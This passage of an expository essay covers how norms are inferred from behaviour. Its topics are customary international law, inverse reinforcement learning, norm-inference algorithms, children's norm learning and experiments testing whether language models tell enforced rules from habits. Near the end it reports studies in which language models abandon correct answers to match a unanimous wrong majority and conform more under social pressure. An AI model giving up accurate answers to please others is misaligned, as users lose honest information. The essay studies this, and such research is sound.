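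In *How Does Customary International Law Change?* (2015), Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Erik Voeten analyzed data on when countries gave up absolute immunity. They explain compliance and change partly by precedent. A government that departs from a customary rule has to consider whether the injured state will retaliate and whether its own example will lead others to abandon the rule. This concern about precedent can keep states following a rule for decades, then speed up its replacement once enough of them have abandoned it.

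The timing of the switches can help show whether countries followed precedent or only their immediate interests. If only a country's own trade mattered, two countries with similar trade should be equally likely to switch, regardless of what others had done. If precedent also mattered, the one whose peers had already switched should be more likely to follow. The comparison is difficult, however, because growing trade affected many countries at once, so their switches could cluster in time even if no government paid attention to the others.

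Even if precedent clearly influenced governments, that would not show that they acted from a sense of obligation. A government may follow its peers because it believes the law has changed, because traders like uniform rules, or because it sees no point in granting an immunity that its own agencies no longer receive. The first reason involves acceptance as law, but the other two require only an empirical expectation.

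### What would tell the explanations apart?

As with the host that spares a visiting president, the best evidence comes when following the pattern no longer benefits the government that follows it. Conduct that rests on a coincidence of interest or on coercion should then end. Cooperation in a repeated game is harder to distinguish from obligation, because it too can survive an occasional loss. But it should break down when both sides know which meeting will be their last, since nobody can punish cheating afterwards. If a government still left the mail sealed on the last day, its conduct would be hard to explain with that model, unless it affected the government's dealings with others.

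True last rounds are rare, and even war, which breaks off diplomatic relations, may not be one. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States housed Japanese diplomats in resort hotels and exchanged them the next year. Both governments still had something to lose, because Japan was holding American diplomats at the time. The good treatment may therefore reflect self-interest rather than respect for the law.

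Reactions by unaffected states help rule out purely bilateral explanations. If a rule is only a bargain between two countries, a third has no reason to object when one of them breaks it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and Iran's government backed them, the UN Security Council unanimously called for the hostages' release. But every Council member had its own diplomats abroad, so none was truly unaffected. As with the buoys, criticism from a state with nothing at stake would be better evidence. Guzman's theory predicts that bystanders will notice a breach, but it implies that they have less reason to condemn it publicly when doing so would hurt their own interests.

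The excuse a government gives for departing from a pattern shows whether it treats the pattern as binding. According to Gray, Britain told France around 1800 that the freedom to fish was only a concession, which Britain could withdraw whenever it was convenient. France complained that seizing the boats violated the usages of civilized nations. In 1898, when an American admiral asked to detain Spanish fishermen, the Navy Department allowed him to capture boats that tried to break the blockade and to detain those likely to aid the enemy. All three positions suited the governments that took them. But Britain claimed it could seize any boat, while the Navy Department gave reasons that would not have justified seizing a harmless boat that did not try to break the blockade.

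## How do algorithms infer norms from behavior, and what can they not recover?

Most algorithms that learn from behavior get only a record of what people did and have to infer something that would explain it. They aren't given reasons, as the Navy Department's admiral was when it explained which Spanish fishermen he could detain.

Suppose a delivery robot starts work at a hospital with a courtyard. The direct route crosses a lawn and takes 10 paces, while a gravel path around the lawn takes 14. The robot's camera shows that 95 of every 100 people take the path. The hospital may forbid walking on the grass, the grass may be wet, or people may just be used to the path. Should the robot keep off the lawn?

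### Working back from behavior to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number for how good each state or action is, and the program looks for the behavior that earns the most over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. A typical method has four steps:

1. Describe the setting as a set of states (such as positions in the courtyard), the actions available in each, and where each action leads.
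2. Choose features that might matter to people, such as the number of paces and whether a route crosses grass, and guess a weight for each.
3. Calculate how people with those weights would behave.
4. Compare this with what they did, adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and go back to step 3.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards that fit a given pattern of behavior. A reward fits if, in every state, the action people take leads to a future worth at least as much as any alternative. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from the standard equations for optimal behavior. If *V*(*s*′) is the value of being in state *s*′ and *a*\* is the action people take in state *s*, then for every other action *a*,

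Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*\*) *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because it makes every future equally valuable. The test therefore rules out some rewards but never leaves only one.

Later methods allow for people who don't always choose the best option. In the most common version, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Let each pace cost *c* and stepping on the grass cost *w*. Since the path is four paces longer, the probability that someone crosses the lawn is

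1/(1 + exp(*w* − 4*c*))

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of these methods for travel behavior, gives the rule that adjusts the weights by comparing how often a feature occurs in the data with how often the model predicts it. With *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0, the model predicts that 88 percent of people will cross the lawn. Only 5 percent do, so the algorithm raises the penalty for walking on grass until *w* is about 4.9 and the model also predicts 5 percent.

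The data determine only the difference *w* − 4*c*, which must be about 2.9. A penalty of 1 per pace and 6.9 for grass fits just as well. Even if the robot knew the penalty per pace, it would learn only that something about the grass puts people off. That could be damp shoes, a fierce groundskeeper or a rule. According to the review, when a model leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can absorb "beliefs, constraints, selection, or equilibrium conditions".

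The numbers become even harder to interpret if the algorithm can give any reward to any move. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior alone identifies a reward only up to a "potential", which is a number attached to each state. Each move's reward is increased by the potential of the state it leads to and reduced by the potential of the state it leaves (with an adjustment if later rewards count for less). If the lawn has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0, stepping onto the grass earns 5 extra points and stepping off loses them. Every route across the courtyard keeps the same total, so people behave exactly as before. But the reward for stepping onto the grass has changed from −4.9 to +0.1, which looks like mild approval. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for more general settings and adds that the reward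 can take any value on behavior that has no chance of occurring.

### Can one assume that people are rational?

These methods assume that people pursue their rewards reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person as a reward plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's biases, and proved that any reward can fit any behavior, given a suitable planner. People who walk around the lawn may dislike grass and act sensibly, love grass and always do the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and walk around it mechanically. Watching them in other courtyards doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover their behavior there too.

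Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behavior doesn't reliably pick out the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The perverse explanations are short by this measure, because a few extra lines turn a description of the behavior into one of them. A realistic account of human biases is much longer, and reversing both its reward and its planner adds almost nothing to its length. The argument depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and they call this part semi-formal. They conclude that an algorithm needs assumptions about people that it can't deduce from observation, and they compare this to Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is".

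The result matters less in practice than it seems to, because nobody designing a hospital robot would seriously consider that the staff always act against their own wishes. Assuming that people are roughly rational rules out such absurd explanations, but it doesn't let the robot determine whether a behavior follows a norm. A rational person may keep off the grass because of a rule, because the grass is wet, or because following everyone else takes less thought.

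### Inferring a prohibition from a route nobody takes

A prohibition may be easier to describe as a limit on what people can do than as a penalty. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the reward as known and looked for constraints, meaning states or actions that people have to avoid. Their algorithm first calculates which routes people would take if nothing were off limits. It then looks for the constraint that rules out the most expected routes without ruling out any that someone took. It adds one constraint at a time and stops when another would hardly improve the fit, because otherwise the best explanation would be that everything nobody did is forbidden.

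Let *m* be the probability that someone who knew of no constraint would take one of the routes it rules out. Removing those routes makes each remaining route 1/(1 − *m*) times as likely, so *n* people who all comply multiply the likelihood by

(1/(1 − *m*))ⁿ

If people care only about distance, and each pace has a weight of 0.5, *m* is 0.88 for the lawn. Seeing ten people all take the path then multiplies the odds that there is a constraint by about 1.7 billion.

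Now suppose the grass is wet and people lose 6 points for getting their shoes wet, a penalty the designer left out of the reward. Then 98 percent would take the path even without a constraint, and observing the same ten people should multiply the odds of a constraint by only 1.2. Almost all of the apparent evidence came from assuming that people cared only about distance. A shared habit has the same effect. If newcomers follow whoever is in front of them, nearly all will take the path even when the grass is dry and nobody minds people walking on it.

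Scobee and Sastry tested the method on simulated trips across a grid of 81 squares. The method found the constraints that affected the trips but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because trips toward the goal would rarely have included that move anyway. Custom likewise misses rules against things that states never wanted to do. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm, which had learned its reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also inferred three constraints that didn't exist.

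The comparison with the empty floor is the most useful part of that design. If people used to cross the lawn when it was just as wet and stopped last month, wet grass doesn't explain the change, but a new fence still could. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behavior that is "infeasible or prohibited", such as exceeding what a weak engine can do or breaking a speed limit, and their algorithm represents both in the same way. It also requires that nobody in the data break the rule, so a single person on the lawn would eliminate the hypothesis that walking there is forbidden.

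More recent methods still need a known reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts a method that compares tasks with different rewards and looks for a constraint they share. This would help if only porters avoided the lawn, because their carts sink into it, but not if everyone avoided it because the grass was wet. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover the forbidden states plus every state from which it is too late to avoid them. If a car needs 30 meters to stop before a cliff, the learned constraint includes those 30 meters, which is too much for a car with better brakes. An algorithm that learns from people's behavior could similarly mistake their safety margin for the rule.

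### Comparing what people did with what they could have done

Researchers who study groups of software agents have built methods specifically for inferring norms. Oren and Meneguzzi presented one at a workshop in 2013 and described it in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020). It assumes that the observer knows every plan people might use to reach a goal. A plan recognizer works out which goal someone is pursuing, and a planner generates the other ways of reaching it. Steps that appear in every observed plan become candidate obligations, and steps that people could have taken but never did become candidate prohibitions.

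Their example is a ban on passing through London on any journey. Suppose travelers can get from Aberdeen to Paris through London or Amsterdam, and all of them choose Amsterdam. The algorithm would list a prohibition on London and an obligation to pass through Amsterdam. It would also list an obligation to go to the airport, which everyone does because nobody can fly from anywhere else.

Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the candidate obligations may be informal conventions, which agents follow because they have no other choice or because the alternatives are less useful to them. They also expected false positives when some plans cost more than others. For example, if Amsterdam is cheaper than London, the algorithm will report a ban on London. They left both problems to future work.

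The basic version permanently discards a candidate obligation if even one person skips the step. An extended version counts how often people take or avoid each step and accepts a norm when the ratio passes a threshold. This tolerates violations, but a frequency threshold still can't distinguish rules that people often break from regular habits, such as rolling out red carpets.

### Assuming that everyone shares the same norms

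*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) builds its method on each agent's assumption that all the others know the same norms and generally follow them while pursuing their own goals. The agent can then treat everyone's behavior as evidence about a single set of norms, without having to work out what each of the others believes.

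The method represents norms as explicit rules. A prohibition, ⟨Prohib, Post⟩, consists of a type of action and a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent may not move to a square that has apples on it and belongs to someone else. An obligation, ⟨Pre, Post, *τ*⟩, consists of a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 percent polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

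After each action *a* in state *s*, with *h* standing for everything that happened before, the observer updates the probability of each possible norm *ν*:

new *P*(*ν*) ∝ *P*(*ν*) × *π*(*a* | *h*, *s*, *ν*), where *π*(*a* | *h*, *s*, *ν*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the total reward an agent could expect after the action, less any penalty for violating *ν*. Suppose a neighbor's apple is worth 3 points to an agent, its own more distant apple is worth 2, and violating a property norm loses it 4 points. Without the norm, the agent would choose its own apple 27 percent of the time. With the norm, it would do so 95 percent of the time. Each time an agent passes up the neighbor's closer apple, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 3.5. Five such choices raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.97.

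In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms in a simulated world of orchards and a river. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. Over 13 runs, it found an average of 83 percent of the real norms, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. Watching for longer had made this worse, as the share was 47 percent after 75 steps. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6 percent of the accepted norms were real.

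Some of the errors were near duplicates of real norms, such as the same rule with a different pollution level, and did little harm. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent polluted, but nobody had the chance to because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. The learner also underestimated a real duty, which was for farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so after 300 steps the learner gave this duty a probability of only about 0.4.

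The assumption of shared norms can fail in several ways. Suppose six of ten agents accept the property norm and pass up the neighbor's apple, while the other four have never heard of it and take the apple. With the numbers above, these ten choices divide the odds of the norm by almost 30, although most of the group considers it binding. The method can handle such differences if they follow visible roles, since a rule can be limited to cleaners, but not if the two groups look alike. Copying can also make the evidence for a norm look stronger than it is. If one agent avoids the neighbor's tree by chance and four others imitate it, the observer counts five independent pieces of evidence when there is only one.

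The assumption can even create norms where none existed. In another experiment, three learners started with no established norms. Each tried following rules that it treated as possible, and the others counted this as evidence that the rules existed. They converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Gény thought customs could begin with mistakes in much the same way.

### What does a reaction add?

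None of these experiments included punishment or criticism. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues had already combined plan recognition with sanctions in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016). For each possible norm, their method tracks the odds that the norm exists relative to the hypothesis that there are no norms. It updates these odds using the route an agent takes and any sign that another agent punished them.

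The method allows for punishment unrelated to norms, such as punishment out of spite. Let *u* be the probability of such a punishment at any step and *v* the probability that someone notices a violation and sanctions it. An observer sees a punishment after a violation with probability *u* + (1 − *u*)*v*, and after any other act with probability *u*. In the experiments *u* was 0.01 and *v* was about 0.98, so a punishment after a violation multiplied the odds that the norm existed by 98, and an unpunished violation divided them by about 50. In a more spiteful group, with *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5, a punishment would multiply the odds by only 3.

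Cranefield and colleagues simulated movement around a network of 35 points governed by seven norms. After 20 observations with few violations, about 65 percent of the plans their learner chose complied with the real norms, and it allowed 96 percent of the plans those norms permitted. By then, Oren and Meneguzzi's method had inferred so many norms that it allowed none of the permitted plans. In this simulation, though, an agent that ignores the norms chooses at random among all the available plans. Cranefield's method therefore shows that behavior isn't random, which would also be true if the agents shared a habit.

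To tell a norm from a habit, one has to compare them directly. Suppose the robot gives a 0.2 probability to a norm against crossing the lawn and 0.8 to a mere habit of taking the path. People take the path 97 percent of the time if there is a norm and 95 percent if it is a habit. After fifty people take the path, the odds of a norm are

(0.2/0.8) × (0.97/0.95)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.71

which is a probability of about 0.41. Then someone crosses the lawn. This is less likely under a norm (0.03) than under a habit (0.05), so the probability falls to 0.30. A nurse tells the person off. If people censure 60 percent of norm violations but only 5 percent of departures from a habit, the odds become

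0.71 × (0.03/0.05) × (0.6/0.05) ≈ 5.1

and the probability is about 0.84. The nurse's reaction multiplies the odds by 12, while fifty compliant people multiplied them by less than 3.

This result depends on the assumed rates. Each row of the table changes only what it describes.

| Change to the example | Probability of a norm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Nobody reacts to the person on the lawn | 0.15 |
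| People follow the habit 98 percent of the time, not 95 | 0.73 |
| People censure half of all departures from a habit | 0.34 |
| People are afraid to speak up and censure only 6 percent of norm violations, and nobody reacts | 0.30 |

In the fourth row, a robot that still assumed a rate of 5 percent would arrive at 0.84 instead of the correct 0.34. This error could happen in any hospital where people grumble about anything unusual. In the last row, the robot can infer almost nothing from silence, just as we can infer little from the silence of a small country that depends on a powerful neighbor.

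Reactions can also mislead when they come from one source. If the robot sees three people get told off for crossing the lawn and treats the reprimands as independent, its probability that a norm exists rises above 0.99. But if the same groundskeeper shouted each time, and would shout at anyone on his grass whatever people at the hospital think, the second and third reprimands add no evidence, and the probability should be about 0.65.

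Gossip creates a different bias. If keeping off the lawn is only a habit, about 50 of every 1,000 people will cross it and two or three of them will be told off. The staff may talk only about those two or three. Hearing two such stories would raise the robot's probability that the norm is binding from an initial 0.2 to 0.93. If it also knew about the people who crossed without trouble, it would reach the opposite conclusion, because two uneventful crossings more than outweigh one reprimand.

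A reprimand also doesn't show which excuses people would accept. A doctor who runs across the lawn to a collapsed patient probably hasn't broken any norm, even if everyone else must keep off. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) develops an algorithm to extract the reasons a norm doesn't apply in a particular context, and the further reasons that make it apply again.

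### Learning from everyone's punishments

A public record of sanctions would reduce the bias from gossip if it also included the occasions when nobody objected. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave simulated agents such a record. Whenever one agent was close enough to punish another with a beam, the record included the situation and whether the first agent fired. Each agent trained a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would approve of a given behavior, and had a built-in motive to punish behavior it predicted the group would disapprove of.

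Groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding and raised average rewards in two simulated problems where everyone gains from cooperation but each agent is tempted to leave the work to others. The norms grew out of chance patterns. The classifiers learned from a few early punishments to expect more, and the agents then punished as the classifiers predicted. So the classifier can learn accurately what the group punishes, but this doesn't show that the group had a reason to start punishing it. On Westra and Andrews' account, the resulting pattern is still a normative regularity because the agents' reactions maintain it. Hart would also ask whether the agents accept the punishment as fair, which the record doesn't show.

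The model assumes that every agent knows which events are sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the beam that agents use to punish each other to a car horn, and admit that drivers also honk to warn of danger. The model also counts every missed chance to punish as approval. The International Law Commission's conditions for silence would not allow this, because an agent close enough to zap another was able to react but may have had no reason to.

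*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions work mainly as information for everyone who hears about them. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, your friend learns something about what people expect of prime ministers, even though you haven't punished the prime minister. A learner that treats sanctions only as penalties for its own acts misses this information. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard reinforcement learner with such penalties, and the learner completed its task without a violation in at most 13 percent of test episodes.

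Even a learner that watches everyone can't always tell what a lack of reaction means. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) describe a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so throwing shells is evidently allowed, but the newcomer can't tell whether it is optional or obligatory. They use a form of probability theory that can assign evidence to "optional or obligatory" without dividing it between the two.

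Their program also stores how common a behavior is separately from whether it is allowed, so it can record that cheating is both frequent and forbidden. It learns from sentences such as "People often run in the park" and "You should share with others", which already distinguish what people do from what they ought to do. The hospital robot, which has only its camera, could record that people rarely cross the lawn. To find out whether crossing is allowed, it would need to see how people react when someone crosses, or ask someone.

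## How well do people and language models tell enforced norms from common habits?

People face the same problem as the hospital robot, and they start paying attention to others' reactions before they can talk. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds who saw how others treated someone who had behaved either like everyone else or differently. The infants' pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when others disapproved of and excluded someone who had conformed, and when others approved of someone who had not. So infants seem to expect conformity to bring approval. That expectation is often right, but anyone who relies on it will sometimes mistake a shared habit for a norm.

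### How people get from common to required

By the age of three, children can infer a norm from a single example. In a 2016 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds saw an adult do something once, with no hint that it was required, and objected when someone else did it differently. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) gives an example of what children of that age tell a puppet that doesn't do as the adult did: "No, it does not go like this!" By five, children also protest violations that would help them win a game, according to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*. Self-interest can't explain those protests, so they are good evidence of a norm.

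Children draw similar conclusions about groups. Roberts, Gelman and Ho told young children about two invented groups whose members did harmless things differently, such as eating different berries. The children disapproved when a member did what the other group did, although nobody had said it was wrong.

Children treat norms and preferences differently when someone tells them which is which. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021), 104 children aged three and a half chose items for a tea party, then heard an adult or another child endorse different ones. The children gave up their own choice more often when the speaker described a convention than when the speaker described a personal preference. Without such labels, children may rely more on what people do than on how people react. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental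 Observation by Young Children* compared these two kinds of evidence and found that the group's actions had more influence.

Adults make a similar inference. In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) found across nine experiments that people judge a behavior more moral when it is common. Participants watched others play a game in which each player could keep some money or invest it for everyone's benefit. They thought investing was more moral than keeping the money. But they judged either choice more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made it, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017).

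In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked 2,671 participants across six studies for their views on a behavior, told them that either 20 or 80 percent of people did it, and asked again. The higher figure made participants rate the behavior as more widely approved of and more moral. The lower figure had a smaller, opposite effect. Beliefs about fairness and conventions changed more than beliefs about harm or personal preferences.

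Part of this is sensible, since people mostly approve of what they commonly do, so a high percentage is evidence of approval. The change in participants' own moral judgments is harder to defend, because the number of players who keep their money has no obvious bearing on whether keeping it is fair. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* suggests a limit to the effect. People found a behavior more acceptable when more *different* individuals did it, but the effect was clear only for behavior that was neither good nor bad to begin with.

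People also distinguish norms from common habits better when they punish than when they judge. In the prisoner's dilemma games in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, participants mainly punished partners who had cheated them, whether cheating was common or rare. They punished players who cheated when most cooperated much more than players who cooperated when most cheated, although both had departed from the majority. Cheats were punished more when most players cooperated, so frequency still had some effect.

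Children's habit of copying needless actions, known as over-imitation, shows a similar mixture. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it may tap the box too, and many psychologists think this happens because the child takes the tap for a norm. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers copied needless actions less when copying meant losing something material. But when copying meant giving up stickers, four- to six-year-olds have still copied a sequence that looked like a ritual, while ignoring one that didn't.

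### A debate with an unwritten rule

In October 2026, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, reported a test of whether language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of human writing, can work out which norms a group enforces. They put a newcomer into a small community that discusses hard multiple-choice questions under a rule that nobody explains. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the two established members were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. Each discussion went as follows:

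1. All three models answer the question and give their reasons.
2. If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the members share their answers and reasoning. If not, the newcomer gets only "No response."
3. The newcomer writes a new message, and the exchange repeats for three rounds.

The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it sees the members' reasoning, so exclusion puts it at a disadvantage. In each 50-question run, the newcomer at first only watched the members talk to each other, then took part more and more often.

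The 48 rules were deliberately arbitrary, so that a model couldn't rely on norms it had learned in training. They included using a check mark, writing exactly three paragraphs, opening with "Great question!" and replacing "therefore" with the made-up word "plok". Some were less arbitrary than others. When the rule was to write at least three paragraphs, the newcomer's messages did so about 66 percent of the time, the highest rate for any rule in the appendix, but a model that usually writes in paragraphs could do this without learning the rule.

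In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the rule, even when Wynn and colleagues used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic. Accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 percent.

Wynn and colleagues then tried four designs for what they call a normative module, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's draft before the members see it.

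| Module | How it edits the draft | Evidence from exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes the draft resemble the members' past messages | None |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then applies the description | Told that members are unhelpful when someone breaks the rule |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member takes the rule to be and how strongly each enforces it | Looks for signs of enforcement |
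| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal | Uses the refusals directly |

All four helped, but the results depended heavily on which model did the editing. The table shows the share of messages that followed the rule.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules and modules | 69% | 36% | 35% |
| Rules that require inserting one item | 83% | 52% | 47% |
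| Rules that require repeating a word | 53% | 19% | 15% |
| Infer + Edit module only | 63% | 6% | 12% |

Direct Edit did best, averaging 61 percent, but these percentages may not measure norm learning. Direct Edit is instructed only to match the communication patterns in the transcripts. If the rule is the only unusual thing that all the members do, copying everything unusual is enough to follow it. Another reason for caution is that the instructions for the other three modules said that a hidden rule existed, a hint that the newcomer with only a memory did not get.

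Some failures probably had little to do with inferring norms. With Qwen3 doing the direct editing, the newcomer opened with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when that was the rule, but opened with "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time when that was the rule. The Contrastive module with Qwen3 followed a rule to include a star symbol 79 percent of the time but never followed a rule to include a star emoji. Its editing instructions require "plain text with no special characters", which conflicts with many of the rules, so the instructions may have caused some of its zero scores. The rates for single rules are also rough. The appendix lists the check mark at 79 percent in one place and 55 percent in another.

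### Copying the members' quirks

In the more important experiment, the members had personal habits as well as the shared rule. One member might like to use a star, while the other kept using the word "side". Nobody enforced these habits, and a newcomer lost nothing by ignoring them. A newcomer that could tell a norm from a habit would copy the rule but not the habits.

The newcomers copied both the rule and the quirks. Combinations of model and module that followed the rule more closely also copied the quirks more, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. The two modules that gave the most weight to sanctions did somewhat better but didn't solve the problem.

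Three of the modules produced a written description of the rule they had inferred, so Wynn and colleagues could check whether the mistake lay in the inference or in the editing. In one run the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module's description included the lightning bolt but also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It assigned each a purpose, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points. In another run the rule was to include a star, but the Contrastive module's description required only that every response contain "velmish".

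Copying a star isn't foolish in itself. Let *p* be the probability that a behavior is required, *c* the cost of copying it and *L* the loss from exclusion. Copying is worthwhile when

*p* > *c*/*L*

If adding a one-character star is a hundredth as bad as being excluded, the newcomer should copy the star even if it is only 2 percent likely to be required. A cautious visitor in a foreign country copies local habits for much the same reason. But a newcomer who copied the star only as a precaution would have described it as possibly required, not as part of the rule, so the written descriptions are stronger evidence of a failure to tell norms from habits than the copying is.

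The models could also have found out which marks were required. If a newcomer uses all four marks (the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish") and the members answer, that reply is equally likely whichever of the four they require, so it doesn't show which ones matter. But four more messages, each leaving out one mark, would show this, since the members refuse only when a required mark is missing. None of the modules deliberately tested its guesses this way. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should check whether a response would have been sanctioned without a given behavior.

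### When copying is expensive

If newcomers over-imitate only as a low-effort precaution, they should stop when imitation becomes a burden. To test this, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A sonnet takes about 110 words, more than half the limit. By the formula above, if using up that space is half as bad as exclusion, a newcomer should write the sonnet only if it is more likely than not to be required.

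Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editor, both fell by more than half with every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. The results support this conclusion, since the combinations that had copied most in the earlier experiment tended to have the largest drops.

But the drop could have other causes. The module has to learn from transcripts full of sonnets and long lists, which may make the real rule harder to spot. A model might also wrongly infer that the sonnet is required and then sensibly accept the burden, in which case it would have misjudged the norm rather than failed to respond to the burden.

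The comparison with preschoolers is suggestive, but the two tasks differ. A child can often see that tapping a box does nothing to open it. In the debates, neither the rule nor the quirks had any visible purpose, so the newcomer could rely only on who did what and who was refused. A closer test would ask children to distinguish one arbitrary rule that a group enforces from several habits it doesn't enforce. We don't know from Keupp's result whether they would do well.

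It is also unclear how far the findings apply to stronger models. The detailed rates come from three small or medium-sized models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. Claude Sonnet's failure came in the version with only a memory, where the newcomer was not told to look for a rule. Wynn and colleagues say that the gap is "not merely a byproduct of insufficient prompting or scale". Their results support the narrower claim that, among the models they tested, the one that followed rules best was no better at leaving out the quirks. Stronger models might well think of the four-message test, but that would need to be tested.

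### When does a group of models have a norm?

Wynn and colleagues decided in advance what the norm was. In a group of models that nobody has set up in this way, an observer first has to find out whether there is a norm at all. The definition of a norm that Anagnou and Salge published in November 2026 yields three tests for this:

1. Does behavior become more alike across the group? If not, there is no regularity to explain.
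2. Does the regularity disappear when members can no longer affect one another's stakes? A stake is anything that changes an agent's behavior when someone threatens or improves it.
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different regularities?

Animals sharing the only water hole fail the second test. The race among trading firms passes it but fails the third, because the race always has the same outcome. Anagnou and Salge call such a pattern social scaffolding.

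By these tests, the members of Wynn's community probably don't have a norm of their own. They follow the rule because they were instructed to, and would presumably continue even if nobody could refuse to answer anyone. Only the newcomer has to comply to avoid a sanction. The experiment still works, since a newcomer to a human group also finds the rule already in place, but it can't show how models would come to enforce a rule.

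### Agreeing with a group that isn't there

Anagnou and Salge first applied their tests to conformity. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the room had given it. Zhu and colleagues adapted the experiment for language models in 2025. They chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it a dialogue in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The model switched to the wrong answer in many cases, and more often when the majority was larger or the model was less certain.

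The pattern is regular, but the other participants are only lines of text that can't respond to the model's output or affect anything it might gain or lose. It therefore fails the second test. Anagnou and Salge call it an *emulated* regularity because the social pressure that once maintained it acted on the people who wrote the training data, not on the models.

Switching can also be a reasonable use of evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model has an 80 percent chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1. Four others independently choose the other answer, and each is right 60 percent of the time. The odds that the model is right become

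4 × (0.4/0.6)⁴ ≈ 0.79

or a probability of about 44 percent, so the model should switch. A person who did this would be learning from the others, not giving in to them.

Bito and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives. They had models vote in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer, after the models heard colleagues argue for the other option. The models conformed more when the colleagues supposedly had extra information, which fits learning. But five of the six models also conformed more when there was a social reason to, such as a named ballot instead of a secret one, a vote that would count in a performance review, or colleagues they would keep working with. A named ballot adds no information about the question and only makes it easier for others to react to the vote.

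So these models respond to descriptions of possible sanctions, which makes it more likely that real sanctions could maintain a norm among them. Anagnou and Salge suggest testing the same models in a setting where others can actually reward or punish disagreement, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to follow instructions. In Zhu's experiment, this training reduced conformity greatly in the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which already conformed little.

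None of these conformity experiments tests whether models confuse what is common with what is *right*, because a model can repeat the majority's answer without judging it any better. One could easily adapt Deutchman's design by asking a model how acceptable a behavior is, asking again in a fresh conversation where it is told that 20 or 80 percent of people do it, and comparing the answers. One would need to ask separately what most people approve of and what is right, because the percentage is good evidence only of what most people approve of.

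### A norm in a small group but not in a large one

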